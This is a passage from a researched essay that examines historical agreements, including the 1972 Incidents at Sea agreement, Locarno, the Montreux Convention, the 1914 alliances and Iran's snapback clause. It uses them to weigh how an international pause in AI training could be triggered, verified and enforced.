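Pedrozo reports that the number of incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, but he takes these figures from an earlier article and does not explain what counted as an incident. Winkler's history, which Bogart reviews in *Incidents at Sea*, lists only some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, or about nine a year. The two counts must be based on very different definitions, or one of them is badly incomplete. The decline is probably real. John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s", a remark preserved by the Federation of American Scientists.

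The agreement may not be the only reason incidents declined. Moss, following Winkler, traces the incidents of the 1960s partly to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets into the same waters, and American combat forces left Vietnam in 1973. Relations were also improving, and the two leaders signed nearly a dozen agreements at the Moscow summit. New technology can also reduce clashes without any agreement. From 1945 to 1960, air duels between the two countries killed more than a hundred airmen, many of them on spying missions. Such clashes became much rarer once American satellites could take the photographs instead (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018).

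Better evidence is that particular practices stopped after one side complained about them. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets had objected. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports both changes. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The two navies kept the meetings out of the news, which made this much easier to say than it would have been in front of journalists.

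The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight violations against the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the May review in protest. A Pentagon lawyer, M.J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow on time but declined the lavish outings. In 1985 the Americans did postpone the review by six months, after a Soviet guard killed an American officer in East Germany.

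In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through the channel set up by the 1972 agreement. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out", and the Soviets did. Another American admiral, Ronald Kurth, found the Soviets eager to make amends at the 1984 review. One American delegate thought this was because the agreement gave the Soviet navy its own relationship with the Americans, which set it apart from the other Soviet services.

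Most of this testimony comes from American officers who took part in the reviews and were proud of them. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, studied American records of the negotiation and judged the agreement less favourably. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* summarises his view that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension.

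### The Mediterranean in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, sixteen months after the agreement was signed. The Soviet Union supplied the Arab states, the United States supplied Israel, and both sent more warships to the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo writes that no serious incidents occurred between the two navies, partly because of the agreement. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004) gives a more alarming account, based on Russian memoirs, interviews and the diary of Yevgenii Semenov, a staff officer with the Soviet squadron.

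On 19 October the American commander, Admiral Daniel Murphy, sent his Soviet counterpart a message asking him to respect the agreement and stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships. The State Department also complained to Moscow. The Soviet staff believed that American jets and helicopters were breaking the rules just as much. Even so, the naval command in Moscow ordered the squadron to comply more closely, which it did for a short while.

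On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send forces to Egypt on his own, and the United States put its military on worldwide alert. The fighting on land stopped the next day. On 26 October the Soviet squadron began intensive practice attacks using the American aircraft carriers as targets, which the two governments had promised not to do. The squadron could have fired 20 anti-ship missiles in its opening salvo on the first day of the war, and 88 by 31 October. Semenov wrote in his diary, "Everybody's waiting only for a signal."

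Soviet officers didn't expect their ships to survive an American air attack, so they had to be able to fire before the carriers launched their planes. The Americans would have had to destroy the missile ships before those ships fired. It was a textbook case of crisis instability. In peacetime, tracking a carrier with a missile launcher had annoyed the Americans but gained the Soviets very little. Now it kept Soviet targeting current for the one salvo they expected to fire, and they broke the promise within a week of Murphy's message.

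Tension eased after 30 October, when Washington allowed the carriers to leave the small area south of Crete where it had kept them and to move west. The move disrupted Soviet targeting of the carriers and suggested that the Americans were standing down. The agreement may well have helped prevent collisions, which mattered with some 150 ships in tense, crowded waters, but it did not stop the behaviour most likely to start a war.

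### The Black Sea in 1988 and 2023

On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the USS *Yorktown* and the USS *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships were sailing through waters that Moscow claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge its rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. Better conduct at sea could not have resolved this, because the governments disagreed about whether the ships had a right to be there at all. The 1972 rules were also written for the high seas.

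The United States and the Soviet Union took nineteen months to settle the question. In September 1989 they issued a joint statement that all warships may pass peacefully through territorial waters without notice or permission. Moscow could accept this fairly easily because its own global navy benefited from the same freedom. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* credits the 1972 agreement with providing the basis for the compromise.

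The agreement's lack of specified distances caused trouble later. In 2016 a Russian admiral who chaired the parliament's defence committee complained that it didn't specify how close was too close. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. The Americans called such passes unsafe. The navies still met in June 2016 and July 2017, and U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* lists recent Russian intercepts among the topics of such meetings.

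On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), this would have violated the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The negotiators of 1972 wrote the rules for pilots and captains. The two sides could have added drones at their annual meeting, much as the first review added merchant ships, but they had not done so. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted cooperation between the two militaries, which Moss lists as an obstacle to any revision.

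### Why China did not want the Soviet rules

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It provided for annual meetings like those under the 1972 agreement but did not include that agreement's signals. The American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they recalled the Cold War.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about seventy miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its crew for eleven days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, finds that the 1998 agreement apparently did nothing to prevent the accident or resolve it. The two sides did not discuss it under the agreement until a special meeting in Guam that September.

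More detailed rules followed in November 2014. They copied the ban on mock attacks almost word for word and included a set of ship-to-ship signals that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed that spring. A 2015 supplement covered encounters between aircraft. Dangerous encounters continued. When the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled the maritime consultations. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. President Xi agreed to reopen military contacts that November.

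The 2014 rules closely resemble the 1972 ones, so the difference is more likely to come from China wanting something the Soviet Union did not. Most American surveillance of China takes place within 200 nautical miles of the Chinese coast, in the zone where international law gives a coastal state rights over fish and minerals. Beijing argues that it may also restrict foreign military activity there. Washington and many other governments disagree. A rule on how to follow a surveillance ship safely implies that the ship is allowed to be there, which Beijing doesn't want to concede. Pedrozo expects that in any negotiation China would demand minimum distances and use them to push American flights further and further from its coast.

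Danger can also be useful to a state that wants another's forces to leave. Shugart argues that Beijing raises the perceived risk to discourage American operations, and treats crisis hotlines as a reward for good behaviour. If he is right, a safety agreement would take away one of China's tools and give it little in return. A Chinese official might reply that the American flights are the provocation, and that ending them would be the simplest way to remove the danger.

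China's harassment has often come from vessels that no navy-to-navy agreement would cover. In March 2009 two cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS *Impeccable* and then stopped in its path, apparently on the orders of Chinese government vessels nearby. The Chinese arrangements are also between defence ministries, whereas the 1972 agreement was between two governments, and Winkler thinks that is one reason Beijing feels free to suspend them.

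Some Americans were also reluctant. In 2011 the head of the US Navy said that the ordinary international rules were enough. Pedrozo feared that a Soviet-style agreement would flatter China by treating its navy as an equal. That objection is much weaker now that China has more warships than the United States.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

The naval rules worked best when a navy gained little by breaking them and the same crews would soon meet again. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mock attack is worth 1 to the navy that carries it out. The victim responds by harassing the attacker in each of their next ten encounters, and the attacker loses 0.3 each time. The attacker would gain 1 and lose 3, so it has no reason to attack. If a crisis raises the gain to 20, a loss of 3 no longer deters it. Something like this seems to have happened in October 1973.

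A pause in AI training would start under the kind of pressure that the fleets in the Mediterranean faced only at the end of October 1973. The same event that triggers the pause makes cheating valuable, and a state that wins outright may never face later encounters in which its rival could retaliate. Cheating would also be much harder to detect than a frigate ramming a ship.

The agreement also left both navies free to build whatever they liked. It limited what captains did with their ships, so neither country fell behind by complying. North and South's pause limits capability and sets the leading country back more than the other, a problem the 1972 negotiators never had to solve. They also dealt with forces under direct military command, while much of the most advanced AI belongs to private companies. A deal that bound only government laboratories would not cover those companies' systems.

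Those who still recommend the model mostly propose a narrower use for it. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, proposes making accidental war less likely through confidence-building measures for military AI, such as sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. Shugart wants to extend the existing US–China rules to drones and uncrewed ships. Commanders would refrain from blinding these machines' sensors or jamming their controls. Each side would also have a way to announce that one of its machines had "gone rogue" and was no longer under its control. Neither side wants a war over a software fault, so their interests here are about as close as those of the two navies were in 1972.

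Other countries have also adopted the 1972 agreement's approach. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed agreements with Moscow on preventing incidents at sea. Chai attributes the 1972 agreement's success to features that others could copy, including simple rules, negotiators from the profession concerned, and very little publicity. Engineers from rival AI laboratories might likewise speak more frankly to one another than diplomats would, provided that they met in private.

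Shugart himself doubts that such measures would restrain a state that has decided to escalate. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, and their soldiers still fought deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, though he thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down. This suggests using naval-style rules for AI accidents and misunderstandings, which is the purpose of the incident channel Washington and Beijing announced in 2026. Enforcing a pause would probably require something stronger.

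Even an agreement with stronger enforcement could include the yearly review. By the time of a takeoff, the people on each side would have met several times and would know whom to ask about an odd meter reading. The drafters should make the meeting hard to cancel, because governments are most tempted to call it off when they have a complaint. Following Cifrino's 1980 argument, the text could provide that an alleged violation brings the next review forward.

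## Treaties that take effect in war: the Turkish Straits, Locarno and alliances

In October 1925 Britain and Italy promised to act if Germany put soldiers back into the Rhineland, the part of Germany that borders France and Belgium. Germany did so in March 1936, and neither country tried to remove them. That July Turkey, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and several other countries agreed on when Turkey should close the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea to warships. Turkey has since applied those rules in two major wars. In both treaties, governments promised in peacetime what they would do in a war or when one was close, so they had far more at stake than the two navies did in 1972.

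### What Britain and Italy promised

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred German troops and fortifications from German territory west of the Rhine and from a strip fifty kilometres wide to the east of it. At Locarno, in Switzerland, Germany voluntarily accepted this demilitarised zone and its borders with France and Belgium. Britain and Italy guaranteed the zone and these borders, but no borders further east. Germany would not guarantee its eastern frontiers, so France signed separate treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia (*What's the context*, a British government history blog, 2015).

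The trigger clause is in Article 4 of the U.S. State Department's text of the *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (1925). If German soldiers entered the zone, France could complain to the Council of the League of Nations, the body that then dealt with threats to peace. Once the Council was satisfied that Germany had broken the treaty, it would notify the signatories, and each had to come to France's assistance immediately. In a "flagrant" case, a guarantor was supposed to help without waiting for the Council, but only after satisfying itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that the troops gathering in the zone made immediate action necessary.

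A guarantor that preferred not to fight could therefore dispute whether the breach was flagrant, urgent or an act of aggression. The treaty also did not specify what kind of help a guarantor owed, or how much.

Britain had also promised to protect Germany from France. In 1923 France had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, over unpaid reparations. According to History Today's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, the Locarno treaty guarded against another such occupation as much as it guarded against Germany. As an impartial guarantor, Britain could hardly plan a war alongside France against Germany, so British and French officers had no joint plan ready when Germany reoccupied the Rhineland.

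### Why nobody acted in March 1936

On 12 February 1936 a member of Parliament asked the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, whether Britain would keep to Locarno's clause on flagrant breaches. A newspaper reported his answer under the headline "Mr Eden's reiteration" (Papers Past, *Great Britain's Pledge*). On 7 March Germany sent 19 battalions and 30 artillery units into the Rhineland, according to a German document cited in Huang (1973), *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*. Hitler argued that France had already broken Locarno by making a pact with the Soviet Union. A speaker in the Commons pointed out on 26 March that the treaty had a procedure for settling this kind of complaint (Hansard, 1936), but Germany had not used it.

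Eden wanted a new and lasting settlement with Germany. The day before German troops marched into the Rhineland, he had invited the German ambassador to begin talks on an air pact, according to his statement in Hansard (1936). He set out his thinking in the *Policy Memorandum of the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, March 8, 1936*. Hitler's move annoyed him partly because Britain could no longer offer the Rhineland as a concession in those talks. He saw that France could "always hold us to our Locarno obligations", but was reassured that the French were not inclined to do so. He wrote that the League Council might find Germany in breach, provided everyone understood that France would not then attack and ask for British help.

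On 9 March, two days after German troops entered the demilitarised zone, Eden told Parliament that Britain would regard itself as "in honour bound" to help if there were an actual attack on France or Belgium (*Mr Eden Speaks*, Papers Past). The treaty also promised help if the zone was violated, but Eden left this out of his pledge.

The Council ruled on 19 March that Germany had broken the treaty. Read literally, Article 4 now required Britain and Italy to come to France's aid immediately, whether or not the breach was flagrant. Neither sent troops to drive the Germans out. Vague drafting made it easier for them to delay, but it can't be the main reason the promise failed.

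France had the strongest claim to help and didn't press it. Its generals told ministers that driving the Germans out would mean mobilising a large part of the army, and an election was seven weeks away. The French foreign minister said that France would not act alone, which Eden called fortunate. Italy was under League sanctions for invading Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), so it had little reason to help the countries imposing them. Huang finds that the dominant view in London came to be that the Rhineland was German territory anyway.

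British leaders also had a strategic reason to hold back. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that they believed the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, and that rearmament would move it back by the end of the decade. Unlike the declining state in the bargaining model, Britain expected to gain on Germany.

Driving the Germans out might have taken little fighting. EBSCO's *German Troops March into the Rhineland* puts the force at no more than 35,000 men and reports that they had orders to retreat immediately if the French advanced. But ministers in Paris and London could not count on a retreat, and they based their decision on how damaging they feared a war would be.

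Eden concluded from the episode that Hitler would repudiate even a freely signed treaty once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough, while Britain would still consider itself bound. He thought this made mutual restrictions dangerous for Britain, but sometimes still worth seeking.

### The rules for the Turkish Straits

In 1936 Turkey also had a demilitarised zone, along the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, under a 1923 treaty. Unlike Germany, it asked the other signatories for new terms, and got them at Montreux on 20 July. A protocol allowed Turkey to send troops back into the zone at once.

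The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936). In peacetime, merchant ships pass freely and warships must give notice, normally of eight days. Countries without a Black Sea coast may together keep no more than 30,000 tons of warships in that sea, or 45,000 if the largest local fleet grows, and none of these warships may stay longer than 21 days. Three articles change the rules for warships in wartime.

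| Article | When it applies | What happens to warships | Who decides that it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | A war in which Turkey is neutral | Those of the warring states may not pass, except to return to base; others pass as in peacetime | The text names nobody; in practice, Turkey |
| 20 | A war in which Turkey is fighting | Turkey lets through whom it likes | No separate decision is needed |
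| 21 | Turkey considers itself in imminent danger of war | Turkey may use its Article 20 powers | Turkey, subject to review |

Article 19 also makes exceptions for action under the League's Covenant and for help to a victim of aggression under a treaty that binds Turkey. Under Article 21, Turkey may stop the threatening state's ships from returning home. Turkey must stop using its emergency powers if two-thirds of the League Council and a majority of the signatories both find their use unjustified. The League dissolved in 1946, so the Council can no longer hold that vote.

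Turkey also supervises the convention, a job it took over from an earlier international commission. It receives the notices, passes them on to the other signatories and publishes a yearly report on foreign warships. Turkey therefore counts the ships, judges when to close the Straits and closes them.

Turkey stayed neutral for most of the Second World War and kept both sides' main warships out of the Straits. The weak point was the convention's definition of a warship, and in the early summer of 1944 several German naval auxiliaries passed through as merchant vessels. After British protests, Turkish officials searched one of them, the *Kassel*, and found military equipment. The foreign minister, Numan Menemencioğlu, who had signed the convention for Turkey in 1936, resigned that June. Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945, and Article 20 then gave it full discretion over the passage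 of warships.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and called it a "special military operation". When Ukraine's ambassador asked Turkey to close the Straits, Turkey answered that it could do so only if the fighting officially counted as a war, according to Fanack's *Montreux Convention Turkey's Card in the Ukrainian Crisis*. Within days the Turkish foreign minister publicly called it a war. The encyclopedia entry *Montreux Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* reports that Turkey refused passage to three of four Russian warships around 27–28 February because their home base was not on the Black Sea.

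Turkey went further than Article 19 required and asked other countries, including its NATO allies, to keep their warships away too. In January 2024 it said it would not let through two minehunters Britain had given to Ukraine. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes its record over eight decades as proper and impartial. That is broadly fair, though British diplomats disputed Turkey's handling of the Straits in June 1944.

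The closure came too late to hinder Russia's preparations. Six Russian landing ships had sailed into the Black Sea about two weeks before the invasion, while the peacetime rules still applied. A state that plans to start a war knows when the trigger is coming and can move its ships first. An AI company that expected a pause could similarly hurry to finish its largest training run. The Montreux rules had more effect later, when they prevented Russia from bringing in a ship from another fleet to replace the cruiser *Moskva*, which Ukraine sank in April 2022.

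### Why Turkey acted and the guarantors did not

Turkey holds both shores of the Straits. It can close them to warships simply by refusing passage, and a navy that objects must either turn back or attack. Britain and Italy would have had to send forces abroad to honor their Locarno guarantee, and perhaps fire first.

Turkey also had its own reasons to refuse passage to the warring navies. Keeping them out protects Istanbul, and treating both sides alike helps Turkey stay neutral. British leaders in 1936, by contrast, thought they had little to gain from a demilitarized Rhineland.

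Some invented figures show why the same sort of clause could work so differently in the two treaties. Suppose that acting would have brought Britain a benefit of 5, through a safer France, and a loss of 25. Britain would then have kept its promise only if breaking it meant a loss of at least 20. If Turkey gains 10 by closing the Straits and loses 3 through Russian displeasure, it benefits from keeping its promise even if nobody can punish a breach.

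Turkey's position has carried some risk. In 1946 the Soviet Union complained about the German ships of 1944 and demanded a share in defending the Straits, and Turkey turned to the United States for support.

North and South could each carry out their AI pause at home, as Turkey can close the Straits, without sending anyone abroad. But North would have to give up a lead just as it became valuable, which the Montreux rules have never required of Turkey. The closest parallel to Turkey might be a country that makes AI chips, or the machines that produce them, and would like the race to slow down. It could stop its exports when the pause was triggered, though it would lose the sales.

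### When the response comes too fast: July 1914

The guarantors of Locarno had plenty of time to find reasons not to act, whereas in July 1914 alliance promises and mobilisation plans left governments very little time to talk.

In a military convention of 1892, France and Russia agreed that if Germany or one of its allies mobilised, they would both mobilise all their forces at once, without having to consult first. Mobilising meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier on railway timetables that staff officers had prepared years ahead. Most armies could mobilise and then wait at the border. But Germany expected to fight on two fronts and planned to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its troops, so German soldiers had to enter Belgium within days of the order.

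Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, a month after a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to its throne. On the 29th Tsar Nicholas II of Russia ordered general mobilisation, but that evening, after a telegram from the German emperor, he limited it to mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that this would wreck the plan for a full mobilisation, and on the 30th he gave the general order again. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war. The German emperor then heard that Britain might keep France out of the war and asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

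Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A.J.P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the statesmen meant only to threaten each other, but their mobilisation plans turned the threats into war. Fritz Fischer, in his 1961 book on German war aims, blamed German leaders' willingness to have a European war, which makes the timetables secondary. Marc Trachtenberg disputed the timetable explanation in his article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (winter 1990–91). He argued that politicians in Berlin and St Petersburg knew mobilisation would very probably mean war, and that the Russians ordered it because they had come to think war unavoidable.

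The alliance treaties were less automatic than they looked. Read literally, the 1892 convention might have required France to mobilise as soon as Austria-Hungary mobilised against Serbia, but France waited until 1 August. Italy, an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary, stayed out, arguing that Austria-Hungary was the aggressor. Russia had no treaty that obliged it to defend Serbia. This supports Trachtenberg's view that people made choices at each step.

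The timetables still made every day of talks risky, since each side feared that the other would use the day to get ahead. They also limited leaders to the plans that had already been prepared. Germany had a plan for an eastern campaign but had stopped updating it in 1913. A German railway general later published a book arguing that the army could have turned east, but the emperor had no way to check this on the evening of 1 August.

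Automatic responses are most dangerous when they threaten the other side. Russia's mobilisation in 1914 made Germany more likely to lose a war, so Germany could not safely wait to see whether Russia would attack. A mutual pause in AI training doesn't threaten anyone in this way. If the trigger were a false alarm, North and South would lose up to ninety days of work. Automatic sabotage or missile strikes would be much closer to the plans of 1914.

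### How often allies keep their word

Political scientists have also counted how often states keep their alliance promises once a war begins. The first studies, in the 1980s, found that allies joined the war only about a quarter of the time.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) argue in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* that this figure understates how reliable allies are. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many don't require anyone to fight. They therefore counted a promise only when its terms covered the war in question. They treated it as kept if the ally fought or stayed neutral as agreed, or if it fought alongside a partner to whom it had promised only neutrality. By this standard, states kept 74.5% of their promises between 1816 and 1944.

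Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the same approach to the years up to 2003 and found that states honoured 50% of their alliance commitments, but only 41% of their defence pacts. Storm (2023) reports these results in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a critical review for Norway's defence research establishment. Her figures imply that states honoured 36 of 59 defence pacts before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards.

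The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliance commitments that wars triggered over two hundred years. The paper also finds that reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traces that drop to a small number of closely related cases.

| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share honoured |
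| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Several kinds, including neutrality | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several kinds, including neutrality | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence pacts only | 61% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts only | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances called on in war | About two-thirds |

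The average is lower in the later years. It is also lower for defence pacts alone, probably because going to war is harder than staying neutral. The average also depends on what counts as helping. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as joining a war only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. Providing arms, money or bases, or having warships nearby, did not count.

On this measure, the United States has kept no alliance promises since 1945. Storm finds only five occasions in the data when an ally could really have called on it. The 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador accounts for two of them, because the United States was allied to both and could not fight for either without fighting the other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American ships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys but did not join the battle. The treaty required the United States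 only to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitution, so it did not clearly break any promise by staying out of the battle. The data exclude NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the attacker was not a state.

Enemies also choose which alliances to test. Suppose that in 80 of 100 alliances, allies would help 95% of the time, and in the other 20, only 30% of the time. If enemies attack 4 of the reliable alliances and 10 of the unreliable ones, allies will help in about 7 of the 14 wars. A researcher who counted only these wars would report a rate of 49%, although the average across all 100 alliances is 82%.

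Something like this may have happened after 1945. Storm calculates that only 19% of the defence alliances active from then until 2003 were tested in the data, compared with 53% in the earlier period. The untested ones include NATO, which may have kept the peace because its members looked likely to fight. The 14% rate is therefore a poor guide to how NATO would behave, but it does suggest that many of the promises enemies chose to challenge were unreliable.

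### Treaties that ask for little

States also choose what to promise, which can make treaties look more effective than they are. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states usually comply with treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that most violations come from unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and that advice and openness would do more good than punishment.

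Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. Governments may comply with their treaties because they avoid treaties that they would be tempted to break. They compare this to a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because her district cut them by 75% and its orchestra still plays no more wrong notes than another district's. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestra switched to easier music.

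They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. In their numerical example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. To keep both to a 5% cut, each must threaten to suspend the treaty for two periods if the other cheats. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so longer punishments are needed. Even a threat never to cooperate again can support a cut of only about 37%.

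The arms treaties of the Cold War fit this argument fairly well. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any more. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. But later treaties made deep cuts without formal penalties, which is the best evidence against Downs and colleagues. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so a comparison with earlier Soviet plans exaggerates how much the treaties changed. They concede that their argument would lose its force if most treaties dealt with problems where nobody gains by cheating.

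Trade agreements are better evidence for their view. When governments agreed on much freer trade in the 1990s, they also made the penalties harder to block. Under the old rules a country could veto a ruling against itself, but the new World Trade Organization could authorise retaliation unless every member objected.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was ambitious and had no such penalties. It allowed countries to convert certain warships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions weighed nearly 36,000. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

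By this standard Montreux is a shallow treaty for Turkey, which might well close the Straits to warring navies without one. Its good record is therefore weak evidence that states keep promises when doing so is hard. Locarno looked almost as easy to keep in 1925, when Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and Britain had little reason to expect a war over the Rhineland. The promise became deep only as Germany rearmed, and nobody raised the penalty for breaking it as that happened. A commitment to pause AI would probably also deepen as its trigger came closer.

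## Iran and the automatic return of UN sanctions

Locarno left Britain and Italy free to decide in the crisis whether to act. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to remove that kind of choice. Under a clause called snapback, a complaint from any one of them that Iran was breaking the deal would start a thirty-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. France, Germany and Britain (the E3) invoked the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September over the objections of Russia and China.

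Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the E3, the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for power stations or, taken further, material for bombs. In return, the others agreed to lift sanctions. Six days after the deal was concluded, the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which gave snapback its legal force.

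### A year's warning

For fifteen years Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and could enrich only at Natanz. For the first ten years it could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges there, all of its oldest model. The Obama administration wanted limits tight enough that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb if it broke the deal. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two or three months.

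The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor all this from the start. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and to let them into Natanz every day if they asked. Instruments would continuously measure enrichment levels, and electronic seals would alert the inspectors if anyone opened them. The IAEA would also monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the main moving parts of centrifuges for 20, so Iran would have needed secret supplies of both to run a secret plant.

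If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it would first ask Iran to explain. If the explanation didn't satisfy the IAEA, it could request access. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from that request to settle the matter. If they didn't, the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's eight parties, had 7 days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran then had 3 days to do it. The Commission needed only five votes to give this advice, so the United States, the E3 and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

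The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, objected that the outline announced that April had suggested "anytime/anywhere" inspections. Twenty-four days is long enough to remove documents or small equipment, though traces of uranium are hard to scrub away. The exchange of questions and answers before the 24 days began also had no deadline.

### The reversed veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) vetoes it. Under the ordinary procedure, Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions on Iran indefinitely. Resolution 2231 instead has the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If that vote fails, the sanctions return, so Britain, France or the United States could restore them alone by vetoing the relief's continuation.

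| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| A party takes its complaint to the Joint Commission | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both, consider it | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| The complaining state notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council votes on continuing the relief | 30 days |
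| If the Council has not voted to continue the relief, the old sanctions apply again | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day |

The parties can lengthen the first two steps if they all agree. Once a state has notified the Council, however, sanctions return if the Council does nothing. If no member proposes a draft resolution within ten days, the Council's president must propose one. The complaining state can still stop the process by reporting that the problem is solved.

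If every step took its full time, 89 days would pass between the IAEA's first request for access and the return of sanctions: 24 for access, 35 for the dispute and 30 for the Council. That left about nine months of the year's warning for the sanctions to work, or for governments to try something else. Anyone drafting an AI trigger would also need to calculate how much of the warning time would remain after each step, probably in weeks.

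The penalty applied only to Iran. If the United States broke its side of the deal, Iran could use the same dispute steps, but notifying the Council would have restored sanctions on Iran itself. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying, and the deal includes its warning that it would do so if the sanctions came back.

### One party leaves

The United States withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 (E3, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*, 2025) and then restored its own sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop meeting some of its commitments, and by November 2019 it was enriching uranium to 4.5%. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out all its commitments under the deal, and it later enriched to 60%. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Iran was probably one or two weeks away from having enough material for a bomb. By that estimate,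 the 89-day sequence could no longer finish before Iran had the material.

The American withdrawal also weakened snapback as a deterrent. American sanctions were already doing much of the damage to Iran's economy, so Iran had less to lose by breaking the limits than it had in 2015.

The United States then tried to use the clause itself in August 2020, two months before the UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional weapons were due to expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Resolution 2231 allows any "JCPOA participant State" to complain, and it names the United States as one. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that leaving a non-binding political deal could not cancel a right that the resolution had given it.

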